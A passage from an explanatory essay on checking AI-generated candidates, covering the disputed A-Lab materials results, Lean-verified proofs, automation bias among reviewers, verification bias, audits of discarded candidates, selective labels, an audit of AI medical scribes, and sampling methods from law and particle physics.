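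To find out what it had made, the A-Lab measured how each powder scattered X-rays, which depends on the arrangement of the atoms. Two machine-learning models compared the pattern with those of known and computed structures, and an automated fitting procedure, Rietveld refinement, estimated how much of each compound the sample contained. If the target made up more than half of the sample, the A-Lab counted it as made. Otherwise it tried another recipe. A false match therefore added a wrong entry to the list of successes and ended the search for a recipe that worked.

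The lab had no measured X-ray patterns for its targets, so Szymanski and colleagues simulated them from computed structures in the Materials Project, the database that had also supplied the targets. Those structures assign one element to each position in the crystal. In many real materials, two elements share the same positions more or less at random, which chemists call disorder. If the database lists an ordered version of a known compound that is actually disordered, the generator will propose that version as a new material. The same entry can then lead the filter to mistake the known compound for the new one, because the two can have similar X-ray patterns.

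A few months after the A-Lab's results were published, chemists from Princeton and University College London re-examined them in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024). They concluded that two thirds of the claimed successes were probably disordered, already known versions of the predicted compounds.

Two years later, the developers published a correction (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2026, *Author Correction*). They had reanalyzed the X-ray patterns by hand, and outside reviewers had assessed the new analysis. The developers dropped one compound because it had been in the training data by mistake. Of the remaining 40 successes, they confirmed 36 and judged four inconclusive, because X-rays alone couldn't distinguish the target from other known compounds. The success rate fell from 71% (41 of 58) to 63%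 (36 of 57).

They also wrote that "novel" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. The paper was first titled *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, and "inorganic" has since replaced "novel" in the title.

The two counts conflict less than they seem to because they measure different things. In the corrected paper, a synthesis is successful if it yields either the ordered or a partly disordered version of the target. A powder that turns out to be a known disordered compound can therefore be a success for Szymanski and colleagues and a failed discovery for Leeman and colleagues. The A-Lab's precision was 90% at making a version of its target. If Leeman and colleagues are right, its precision at making materials new to chemistry was no more than about a third. The two sides still disagree about whether making a disordered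 version confirms the prediction of an ordered one.

### GNoME's predicted crystals

Szymanski and colleagues had also checked their targets against a database from Google DeepMind, whose GNoME project predicted crystals on a far larger scale. Merchant and colleagues (2023) announced 2.2 million new structures in *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* and considered about 380,000 of them the most stable. Neural networks selected promising candidates, and a physics calculation called density functional theory then estimated each one's energy. A crystal counts as stable if breaking up into other compounds would not lower its energy.

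This calculation is a better check than a second opinion from the networks, but it has errors of its own, and it doesn't show whether anyone can make the crystal. The A-Lab ran into both limits. Every attempt to make one manganese compound yielded lanthanum manganite instead, a familiar material that the calculations wrongly rated as highly unstable. Among all 57 targets, Szymanski and colleagues saw no clear relation between calculated stability and success in the laboratory. (The targets had all passed a stability filter already, so the remaining differences between them were small.)

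The materials chemists Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) reviewed GNoME's predictions in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* and found scant evidence of compounds that were novel, credible and useful. In GNoME's favor, Merchant and colleagues had reported that other researchers had independently made 736 of the structures, about 0.2% of the 380,000. That figure isn't a success rate, because nobody has tried to make most of the rest. The review *From prediction to realization* describes the same gap across the field, where AI has predicted millions of stable structures and researchers have made only several hundred. GNoME's precision is therefore unknown, and it would remain so even if chemists made another thousand crystals of their own choosing. To estimate it, they would have to try to make a random sample of the predicted structures and report the failures.

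### What Lean can check

Mathematicians have a much stronger outside test. As *From Solvers to Research* explains, a language model can suggest any steps it likes for a proof in Lean, and other untrusted programs can help it. Only the kernel, the part of Lean that checks the finished proof against logical rules, has to be reliable. If the model misses the same gap in ten drafts, the kernel will reject all ten. A false proof could still pass if the kernel had a bug or if the proof relied on an extra axiom that nobody noticed. People can guard against these risks by running a second, separately written checker and listing the axioms the proof uses.

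Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows how much independent checking can do. The first version, of 20 November 2026, was 17 million lines long. Reading it at 1,000 lines an hour would take about eight working years, but the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in a day. Alpöge works at Anthropic and found the proof with the company's model, so the same organization had built the generator, used it and announced the result. The checks didn't require anyone to trust Anthropic. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician outside the company, then ran his own computer checks, which he describes in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They confirmed the result, its extension to a wider family of functions, and a 76,000-line version that had appeared five days after the first.

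People still have to check the formal statement. This is fairly easy for the Riemann hypothesis, whose wording mathematicians have agreed on since the 19th century, but would have been much harder for the misread Erdős problems. In *DeepMind's Aletheia Erdos problem* (Asher, 2026), a discussion among Lean users, Joseph Myers argued that formal proofs could help separate Aletheia's flawed answers from the technically correct ones, but would help much less in finding the interesting ones. Even separating them perfectly would have raised the share of answers to the intended question only from 6.5% to 21%. Kevin Barreto wrote in the same thread that he had pushed for translating the answers into Lean, but that this was rejected because of the work needed to check every statement.

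The quantum Yang–Mills proof required more human judgment. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that pure Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. The formal statement has to specify what it means for a quantum field theory to exist, which is much more complicated than stating where the zeros of a function lie. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November, according to *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026). The proof settles half of a Millennium Prize problem. The other half, whether the theory has a "mass gap", was still open in late November.

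The committee also complained in its report, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work on which the proof rests. A proof checker such as Lean can't detect this problem because it accepts any valid argument, whether the main idea is new or borrowed. Somebody who knows the literature has to trace where the ideas came from. Dividing the credit between a person and a model is harder still, because the finished proof doesn't record who contributed what. For the Riemann hypothesis, the main evidence is Alpöge's own account, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

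## Can reviewers catch the errors in a shortlist?

Most shortlists have no checker like Lean, so people have to find the errors by reading. If an expert needs 30 minutes per item, reading the 1,080-item shortlist from the earlier example takes 540 hours, or thirteen and a half weeks of full-time work. That yields 90 good candidates, at six hours each. Reading all 10,000 candidates would take 5,000 hours, or 50 hours for each good one.

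These figures assume that the reviewers make no mistakes. If they accept all 90 good items but also some of the 990 bad ones, precision after review looks like this:

| Bad items wrongly accepted | Good accepted | Bad accepted | Precision after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90 | 0 | 100% |
| 10% | 90 | 99 | 47.6% |
| 20% | 90 | 198 | 31.3% |
| 50% | 90 | 495 | 15.4% |

A reviewer who rejects 90% of bad items sounds reliable, but more than half of what that reviewer approves would be wrong.

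A second reviewer would need to read only the accepted items, which at a 20% error rate means 288 items and another 144 hours. If the two reviewers' errors were independent, about 40 bad items would remain and precision would rise to 69%, but reviewers share habits that lead them to the same mistakes.

### Following wrong advice

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. Every item on a shortlist comes with such a recommendation, because the filter has already approved it.

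The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. For each mammogram, they saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. No real AI was involved, so the experiment measured how people respond to supposed AI advice, not how they work with an actual product.

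Experience helped more in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) in 20 brain scans. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without the AI. Very experienced readers called it unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings with or without the AI, though 30 readings are too few to rule out a modest effect.

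People can also judge an item correctly and still follow the AI's wrong advice. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a simulation in which trainee radiologists sometimes classified a breast image correctly while the AI's risk estimate was wrong. In 19.4% of those cases, they still changed the patient's treatment plan to follow the AI.

Advice that is right often enough is still worth having. In a radiography experiment, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. At those rates the feedback helps on balance if it is right more than about 26% of the time. On the example's shortlist, the filter's approval is right only 8.3% of the time, so the same reactions would lower the reviewers' accuracy by about three points. (This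 is a rough comparison, since reading X-rays is a different task.)

Machine advice also influences where people look. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, planted 48 faults in 12 small programs and had 29 developers review them. Developers who started from a review written by GPT-4 kept 89% of the issues it raised and mostly looked at the lines it had commented on. They found a median of 50% of the planted faults, the same as developers who worked alone, and saved no time. Even developers given a review that listed every planted fault saved no time, because they had to check each comment against the code.

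AI code reviewers newer than GPT-4 also miss many defects. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026) found that the best ones catch about a third of known defects. Gemini Code Assist, a weaker tool, made useful comments 78% of the time but caught only 8.1% of the defects, so a developer who checked only the code it flagged would miss nearly all of them.

Some reviewers are more suspicious of machines than of people. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists checked first readings of mammograms from 220 women, some by an AI and some by other radiologists. The odds that they corrected a wrong reading were about twice as high when it came from the AI. But the AI also raised more false alarms, and the extra suspicion only partly made up for this. Final accuracy was 80.8% when the AI read first and 85.0% when a person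 did. Across both kinds of first reading, the second radiologists let 201 of 394 false alarms stand, a rate close to the worst row of the table above.

Suspicion can also lead people to reject good work. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (2026), 111 students and 14 professionals chose between fixes for security flaws. Participants tended to abandon their first choice if they learned that an AI had written it, whatever its technical merit. It remains unclear whether suspicion or automation bias is stronger in everyday code review. In October 2026, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* was still calling for controlled studies of automation bias and fatigue among people who review AI-written contributions.

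### Missing what is rare

People are more likely to miss things that rarely appear, which psychologists call the *prevalence effect*. It doesn't depend on AI advice. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed an experiment in which 57 students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. In most rounds, 10% of the cells were cancerous for one group and 90% for the other, and the students knew these proportions. At 10%, they missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells on average, and at 90%, they called more than half of the non-cancerous cells cancerous.

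The effect on a shortlist therefore depends on its precision. In the example, good items are rare, so reviewers may reject too many of them. If they missed 51.1% of the good items and wrongly accepted 10% of the bad ones, they would keep 44 good items and 99 bad ones, a precision of 31%. On a list that is 90% good, errors are rare, so reviewers may accept too many of them. If they accepted every good item and half of the bad ones, they would raise precision only from 90% to about 95%, after reading the whole list. Experts who can test an item, such as by running a program, should be less prone to these mistakes than students judging by eye.

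Adding reviewers doesn't necessarily help. In the 10% group, majority votes of seven students missed even more cancerous cells than individuals did. Voting favors the more common answer, so it increases errors when the average person is wrong more than half the time. If seven people each have an independent 48.9% chance of spotting a cancerous cell, the chance that a majority spots it is about 47.6%.

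Epping and colleagues then tested remedies with 290 people on a medical labeling platform, which mixes in images with known answers and tells people how they did on those. One in five of the images to be labeled was cancerous. When the feedback images had the same proportion, individuals missed 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells. Raising the proportion in the feedback to half reduced the misses but increased false alarms.

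A statistical correction worked better. The researchers asked for probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers, and used the images with known answers to correct each person's estimates and then the group's average. In groups of nine, this cut misses from 28% with simple votes to about 9%, with a false alarm rate of about 3%. So the prevalence effect can be reduced a lot, but only by someone who already knows the answers for some of the items.

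### Justifications from the system under review

A generator-filter can also supply an argument for each candidate, such as an explanation of why a flaw is dangerous. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested how such arguments affect readers who can't check the answer themselves. They showed 125 high-school graduates, in five groups, problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam with an AI's answers, half of them wrong. Three of the groups saw the following:

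| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Answer and an argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them. Their figures support a somewhat weaker claim, since acceptance rose more for right answers than for wrong ones. Each group had only 25 people, each judging four wrong answers, so the differences in the last column could easily be due to chance. It is clearer that none of these readers could tell right answers from wrong ones very well. If they reviewed the example's shortlist and accepted items at the rates in the bottom row, precision would rise only from 8.3% to 11.6%.

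Experts respond differently to different kinds of justification. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) had 101 American radiologists diagnose 20 cases, some without help and others with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. When GPT-4 gave a wrong diagnosis with little or no explanation, radiologists followed it 25% to 31% of the time. When it gave a ranked list of five diagnoses, each with a short justification, they followed a wrong first choice 63% to 80% of the time. GPT-4 was wrong in only five to seven cases in these two formats, so the rates depend heavily on which cases those were.

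Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning followed wrong diagnoses less often, about 30% of the time. Their overall accuracy was 12.2 percentage points higher than that of radiologists without AI, but GPT-4's diagnoses were also slightly better in this format. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, the step-by-step explanations had no significant effect.

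In one experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), explanations helped people catch an AI's errors on logic questions from the American law school admission test. People who saw only the AI's answer corrected 27.5% of its errors, while those who also saw its explanation corrected 47.5%. Explanations brought no such gain on visual puzzles. In a separate test with 27 people, they raised confidence in the answers to such puzzles without raising accuracy.

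One plausible reason is that readers can check a verbal argument against the question step by step, but can't easily do that with a description of a visual pattern. Material that reviewers can check helps them more than a fluent summary does. Luo and colleagues' AI auditor, for example, did better with logs and code than with the finished paper alone.

Better models may not write justifications that are easier to check. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, had 19 students judge AI answers to competition mathematics problems. The students were right 83.6% of the time without the AI's justifications and 80.9% with them, a difference too small to show that the justifications did harm. In a larger test with AI models as judges, the most accurate of seven models tended to write the least useful justifications for telling right answers from wrong ones, mainly because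 their errors were harder to spot. A stronger generator makes fewer errors, but reviewers may catch a smaller share of them.

### What the breast-cancer trials measured

The best evidence that AI sorting can help reviewers comes from breast-cancer screening. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that the AI sent high-risk mammograms to two radiologists and the rest to one, and gave the radiologists decision support. *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence* reproduces interim figures for about 80,000 women, which show 6.1 cancers found per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without. The reading workload was 44.3% lower with AI.

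To measure how many cancers the screening missed, the researchers counted *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). This met the trial's requirement that AI should not raise the rate by more than 20%, but it doesn't prove that AI lowered it. Sensitivity, also called recall, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and the share of healthy women wrongly flagged was the same.

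*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that PRAIM, a much larger German study of 463,094 women, also found more cancers with AI (6.7 per 1,000) than without it (5.7 per 1,000).

These results don't carry over directly to reviewing a shortlist. In MASAI, at least one radiologist read every mammogram, including those the AI rated low-risk, and later diagnoses revealed many of the cancers that both the AI and the radiologists had missed. Reviewers of the 1,080-item shortlist see none of the 8,920 discards, and no later diagnosis reveals the ten good candidates among them. MASAI also had a control group, so its researchers could compare the new process with the old one. Finally, the AI hadn't produced the mammograms it sorted, so it could not repeat mistakes made in generating them.

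### Job applications with low scores

People may not look at low-ranked items even when they can see them. In March 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, asked businesses to review their use of automated hiring decisions (*Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process*, 2026). Its evidence came from more than 30 employers who talked to it voluntarily between March 2025 and January 2026. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* notes that this was not an audit, so the evidence can't show how common the problem is across the country.

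The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that it frequently saw evidence that hiring managers were unlikely to review the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates. Managers either rubber-stamped those rejections or didn't get involved at all, but most of the employers said that their tools only supported decisions because managers reviewed the scores and chose the candidates themselves.

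In one case study, the tool rates candidates red, amber or green, and the manager can read everyone's answers. The manager was trained to review every score, but reads the green applications first, looks at some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO counts those rejections as solely automated decisions, even though a person clicked the button. It told employers either to give every candidate meaningful human review or to apply the legal safeguards for automated decisions.

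## How much that mattered does the filter discard?

A hiring manager can open a low-scoring application, but people who review a generator-filter's shortlist usually don't receive the discards. In the running example, the filter holds back 8,920 candidates, ten of them good. Reviewers who read only the shortlist will find the other 90 good candidates and could easily conclude that the filter misses none.

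Medical researchers call this *verification bias*. It arises when doctors give the definitive test, such as a biopsy, mainly to patients whose screening test was positive. Most patients the screening test missed then never get a diagnosis, so the screening test's sensitivity looks too high.

### Correcting for the missing biopsies

*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives a hypothetical example in which doctors scan 500 patients for cancer. Of these, 100 patients have abnormal scans, and 75 of them have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. The other 400 patients have normal scans, but 40 of them have a biopsy anyway, which finds cancer in five. Among the patients who had a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%.

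A correction that Begg and Greenes proposed in 1983 treats the patients with a biopsy as typical of everyone with the same scan result:

| Scan | Patients | Biopsies | Cancers found | Rate | Estimated cancers among all patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 66.7% | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 12.5% | 50 |

By this estimate, the scan caught 67 of 117 cancers, a sensitivity of only 57%. Its specificity, the share of healthy patients it correctly clears, rises from 58% to 91%.

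The correction assumes that only the scan result affected who had a biopsy. If doctors chose the 40 patients with normal scans because of other symptoms, cancer was probably more common among them than among the other 360, and the corrected sensitivity would be too low. De Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues point out in *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2011) that the data can't show whether doctors relied on unrecorded information.

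Using a weaker test on the negatives causes a different error. De Groot and colleagues describe a study of a quick bedside test for elbow fractures, in which researchers planned to X-ray patients who tested positive and telephone the others a week or so later. But 181 patients with a negative result had an X-ray anyway, and in an estimate based on X-rays alone, the share of negative results that were correct was below the required 97%. An audit in which experts read the shortlist and a language model checks the discards would have the same weakness.

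Even when the correction's assumption holds, one or two cases can change the corrected figure a lot. The corrected sensitivity would be 77% if the 40 biopsies had found two cancers, 87% if they had found one, and 100% if they had found none. Cronin and Vickers found a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% because it had found no missed cases. They calculate that finding just one would have cut the figure to 70%.

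### An audit of 300 discards

Good candidates are even rarer among the running example's discards. Suppose reviewers draw 300 of the 8,920 at random and read them, which takes 150 hours at 30 minutes each. Each good candidate has a 3.4% chance of being in the sample, so the chance that the sample misses all ten is about 0.966 to the tenth power, or 71%. No audit result would give the true recall of 90%. With the Begg and Greenes correction, the estimate is 100% if the audit finds no good candidates, 75% if it finds one and 60% if it finds two.

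If reviewers find no good candidates in a random sample of discards, they can still estimate an upper limit on the share that is good. If that share is p, the chance that n random draws are all bad is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After 300 draws without a good candidate, the reviewers can be 95% confident that at most about 1% of the discards are good. But 1% of 8,920 is 89 candidates, almost as many as the shortlist contains, so recall could be as low as 50%.

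| Discards audited | Chance of finding none of the ten | Most that could be missing if the audit finds none | Lowest recall consistent with that |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 89% | 268 | 25% |
| 300 | 71% | 89 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 30% | 27 | 77% |
| 3,000 | 2% | 9 | 91% |

An audit therefore has to be about as long as the shortlist before a clean result is very reassuring. (Measuring recall by planting candidates with known answers takes less work.) The rule also depends on reviewers recognizing good candidates. If they overlooked half of them, as the students in the blood-cell experiment did with cancerous cells, a clean audit of 300 would rule out only a share above about 2%.

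A small audit is still worth doing because it can expose a very bad filter. The second filter described at the start discarded 8,920 candidates, 810 of which were good. A random sample of 300 discards would contain about 27 good candidates.

### Retraining on reviewed candidates

Missing verdicts also make it hard to test a better filter. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) describes this difficulty in bail decisions, where researchers can't learn whether a defendant the judge didn't release would have returned to court. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) gives an example from lending. Repayment records show who was right when loan officers approved an application that an AI would have refused, but when the officers refused one that the AI would have approved, there was no loan to repay.

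Without further assumptions, researchers can only calculate a range. Suppose the AI would approve a group of applicants whom the officers refused, and the group makes up 10% of all applicants. This group could make the AI's overall error rate anywhere from 10 points lower than the officers', if everyone in it would have repaid, to 10 points higher, if everyone would have defaulted. Similarly, a developer who tests a new filter on old reviews can count the bad candidates it would remove from the shortlist, but not the good ones it would recover from the discards.

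Statistical corrections can narrow the range, but *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) notes that they commonly assume every case had some chance of selection. A fixed cutoff breaks this assumption because candidates scoring below it have no chance. A model trained on the reviewed cases can still make predictions about those candidates, but only by extrapolating. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) also gives exact answers only under assumptions of this kind.

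If the developer retrains the filter on the reviewers' verdicts, the filter's blind spots can become permanent. Chien, Roberts and Ustun (2023), in *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems*, simulated a lender that retrained its model after each of 12 rounds of applications. One group made up 15% of applicants, and the first training set left out everyone in that group who had repaid. The model then approved nobody from the group, so it never received the evidence that would have corrected it. With complete starting data, it would have approved 58.6% of the group's applicants.

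The lender would not have seen the problem in its own figures. Chien and colleagues measured the AUC, which is the chance that a model ranks a random good applicant above a random bad one. Among approved applicants, the flawed model scored 0.795 and the model with complete starting data scored 0.779. On a representative sample, the flawed model scored 0.671 and the other scored 0.777.

Approving a random 1% of rejected applicants raised the flawed model's true score to 0.738. Random approval can be slow to reach the excluded group when that group is small. If a lender rejects 100 people a round and one of them belongs to the group, a 1% sample will take about 100 rounds on average to include a member. In drug discovery, Chien and colleagues note, the excluded group could be promising molecules that don't resemble any known drug.

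More retraining doesn't necessarily help. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) proves that retraining only on accepted cases can produce a model arbitrarily far from the one that retraining on all cases would produce, even if the model's decisions don't affect how people behave.

### 13,678 possible errors in clinical notes

AI scribes listen to medical consultations and draft notes for a clinician to sign. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, August 2026), an audit of three commercial scribes, shows how much a real pipeline can discard at each step. The audit covered 565 notes that the scribes drafted from 142 recorded or scripted consultations.

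Claude Opus 5 searched each note 12 times, 11 times for a particular kind of error and once for anything else. It proposed 13,678 errors and rated the importance of each. Those it rated low were discarded, and the rest went to a panel of two models, Claude Opus 5 again and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which were told to reject a proposed error if there was any defensible reason to. When they disagreed, GPT-5.4 decided.

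| Outcome | Candidates | Share of all proposed | Checked by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped by the importance filter | 7,780 | 56.9% | None |
| Rejected by the panel | 5,280 | 38.6% | 13 rated highly important, and 10 omissions |
| Upheld by the panel | 618 | 4.5% | 33 |

At least one upheld error appeared in 31.3% of the notes. Some notes of telephone calls, for example, described a physical examination that could not have taken place. The 618 include many duplicates because several searches often found the same mistake. Fox and colleagues estimate that the 618 represent about 265 distinct errors.

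The errors the panel upheld were mostly real. A physician on the research team judged a random sample without knowing the panel's verdicts and confirmed 20 of the 21 upheld errors in it. An independent clinician confirmed all 12 others that they reviewed. But the physician's sample also contained nine candidates that the panel had rated highly important and then rejected, and the physician judged all nine to be real errors. The independent clinician judged four more such candidates to be real.

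Fox and colleagues explain that the panel rejects candidates on grounds listed in its strict instruction, such as documentation conventions or reasonable clinical inference. A rejected candidate can therefore be a real error that the audit's rules exclude. This is a fair account of a strict standard, but it doesn't fully explain the nine rejections. The panel's recorded reasons include that these candidates were immaterial, although it had rated them highly important.

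The sample came from 1,697 such rejections. Nine out of nine is too few for a precise estimate, but it suggests that at least 72% of the rejections, or about 1,200 candidates, would count as real by the physician's standard. The panel upheld 317 highly important candidates, so its recall for important errors would be at most about 21%.

The clinicians may have been inclined to agree. They accepted 45 of the 46 candidates they saw, and the researchers had not included any they knew to be false. In another session, the same physician reviewed ten omissions that the panel had rejected, judged eight, and agreed with the panel's rejection of all eight. But there the physician judged whether the study should have counted the omission, whereas the earlier question was whether the candidate was a genuine documentation failure. Most of the ten items also showed only part of the note.

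A controlled test confirmed how much the standard matters. The researchers had Claude Opus 5 re-review the 1,295 candidates from about a fifth of the notes, replacing the original instruction to "be a hard skeptic" with the question "would you flag this back to the person who wrote it?"

| Reviewer and instruction | Candidates upheld | Notes with at least one upheld error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
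| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Full panel, strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The lenient review upheld all 134 candidates the panel had upheld and 889 more. If its verdicts were right, the panel's recall on these candidates was only 13% (134 of 1,023). Fox and colleagues don't consider either standard the true one. The choice of model also mattered, but less, and Claude Opus 5 was the harsher judge even though it had proposed all the candidates.

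The strict instruction also changed which kinds of error the panel upheld. In the full audit, the panel upheld 32.2% of the suspected wrong doses and measurements but only 6.1% of the suspected omissions. A reviewer can check a dose against the transcript, but deciding that a note should have included something takes judgement. A reader of the 618 findings could therefore think that scribes rarely leave things out.

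Nobody sampled the 7,780 candidates that the importance filter dropped, which Fox and colleagues describe as "a bin nothing in this paper audits". The importance ratings were unstable, which is one sign that the dropped candidates included errors worth finding. Of the candidates that reached the panel, Claude Opus 5 rated 1,211 highly important when it proposed them, but the panel later rated 2,014 highly important.

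The other sign comes from a pilot study, where an earlier panel also reviewed the low-rated candidates. It upheld 148 of the 361 rated high or medium (41%) and, by subtraction, 26 of the 105 rated low (25%). If low-rated candidates had done as well relative to higher-rated ones in the main audit, the panel would have upheld about 490 of the 7,780, nearly doubling its total. This estimate is rough because the pilot used different models and a different panel. Putting 300 of the dropped candidates before the panel would probably have cost less than $30, since the whole audit cost about $530 in model calls.

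### Sampling the discards in lawsuits

Lawyers use an *elusion test* to estimate how many relevant documents a search missed. Each side in an American lawsuit may have to give the other its relevant documents, which lawyers call *responsive*, and often uses search terms or software to find them in a huge collection. In the test, people review a random sample of the documents left behind, known as the *null set*. According to the law firm Sidley, the null set includes documents that matched no search term and documents that human reviewers rejected, so the test covers mistakes made by both the search and the reviewers.

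*There is no one size fits all sample size*, from ACEDS, an association of electronic-discovery specialists, explains why elusion tests have become popular. When responsive documents are rare, a random sample of the whole collection has to be very large to contain enough of them for a useful estimate of recall. An elusion test measures only the share of discarded documents that are responsive, which is easier to estimate and understand.

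In a 2023 patent dispute between Deal Genius and O2COOL over a fan worn around the neck, a court-appointed official had the parties agree to such a test. According to FindLaw's text of the ruling, the null set held 590,706 documents, and Deal Genius found two more responsive documents in a sample of 2,397. That suggests about 490 in the whole null set, though the true number could plausibly be from 60 to 1,800.

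Whether 490 is a lot depends on how many responsive documents the search had already found. If it had found 500, recall would be about 50%, and if it had found 50,000, about 99%. ACEDS's *The elusion illusion and the AI revolution* warns that an elusion sample alone can overestimate recall, and recommends also sampling the documents people have already reviewed. Deal Genius also reviewed its own sample, and a party that misunderstands what counts as responsive can make the same mistake in the search and in the test.

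### Recording random collisions

An elusion test is possible only if somebody has kept the discards. At the Large Hadron Collider, bunches of protons cross tens of millions of times a second, and detectors can record only a tiny fraction of the results. A filter called a *trigger* immediately selects what to keep, and everything else is lost, so physicists have to arrange their random sample in advance.

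*Calorimeter-Based Triggers at the ATLAS Detector for Searches for Supersymmetry* (2012) describes random triggers at ATLAS, one of the collider's detectors. These triggers record a crossing regardless of what happens in it. ATLAS also has "minimum-bias" triggers, but these require some sign of activity, so their sample isn't purely random.

*The ATLAS Trigger System for LHC Run 3* (2024) describes a "zero-bias" trigger that recorded about ten events a second in 2022. When an ordinary trigger fires, the zero-bias trigger records the detector one full turn of the beam later. Busier crossings are therefore more likely to enter the sample, but events are not selected for what they contain. Physicists use these events mainly to study the detector and to add realistic background to simulations, not to look for discoveries that the other triggers missed.

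A generator-filter could do something similar by sending reviewers a random 3% of its candidates regardless of score, or 300 candidates in the running example. The sample would remain available even if the developer deleted the discards. It would also give every candidate some chance of a verdict, which the corrections for selective labels require.

But random samples rarely contain what people are looking for. *Trigger efficiencies at BES III* (2010), about a detector in Beijing, calls random events the ideal way to measure how much a trigger misses, though it explains that too few remain once physicists select the kind of event they want to study. The team instead took events that had passed a trigger based on one part of the detector and counted how many also met the conditions of independent triggers based on other parts.

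Reviewers could check a filter in the same way. Suppose a second filter with the same pass rates and independent errors scores all 10,000 candidates in the running example. It passes 90 good ones, 81 of which are also on the first filter's shortlist, so the first filter's estimated recall is 81 out of 90, or 90%, which is correct. Reviewers would have to read the 900 discards that the second filter passed, but they would find nine of the ten good candidates that the first filter discarded, while a random sample of 900 discards would contain about one. The method depends on the errors being independent. If the two filters' verdicts on good candidates had a correlation of 0.5, the second would recover only four or five of the ten, and the estimated recall would be 95%.

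## Can the system's own error rate be trusted?

A system can also estimate its own error rate, which would spare reviewers an audit. Software that identifies proteins has done this for almost two decades. It lists its discoveries with a claimed false discovery rate, usually 1%, and biologists rely on that figure because they can't check thousands of identifications by hand. Outsiders have tested these claims by planting false entries that the software can't tell from real ones, and have sometimes found that the true rate was several times higher than claimed. A similar test would work on an AI system that filters its own candidates.

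### How decoys measure errors

To find out which proteins a sample contains, a laboratory cuts them into short pieces called peptides and puts these through a mass spectrometer. The machine breaks up the peptides and records the masses of the fragments as a spectrum. Software then compares each spectrum with a database of peptides that might be in the sample and keeps the best match. A spectrum can have a best match even if the right peptide isn't in the database, so many matches are wrong.

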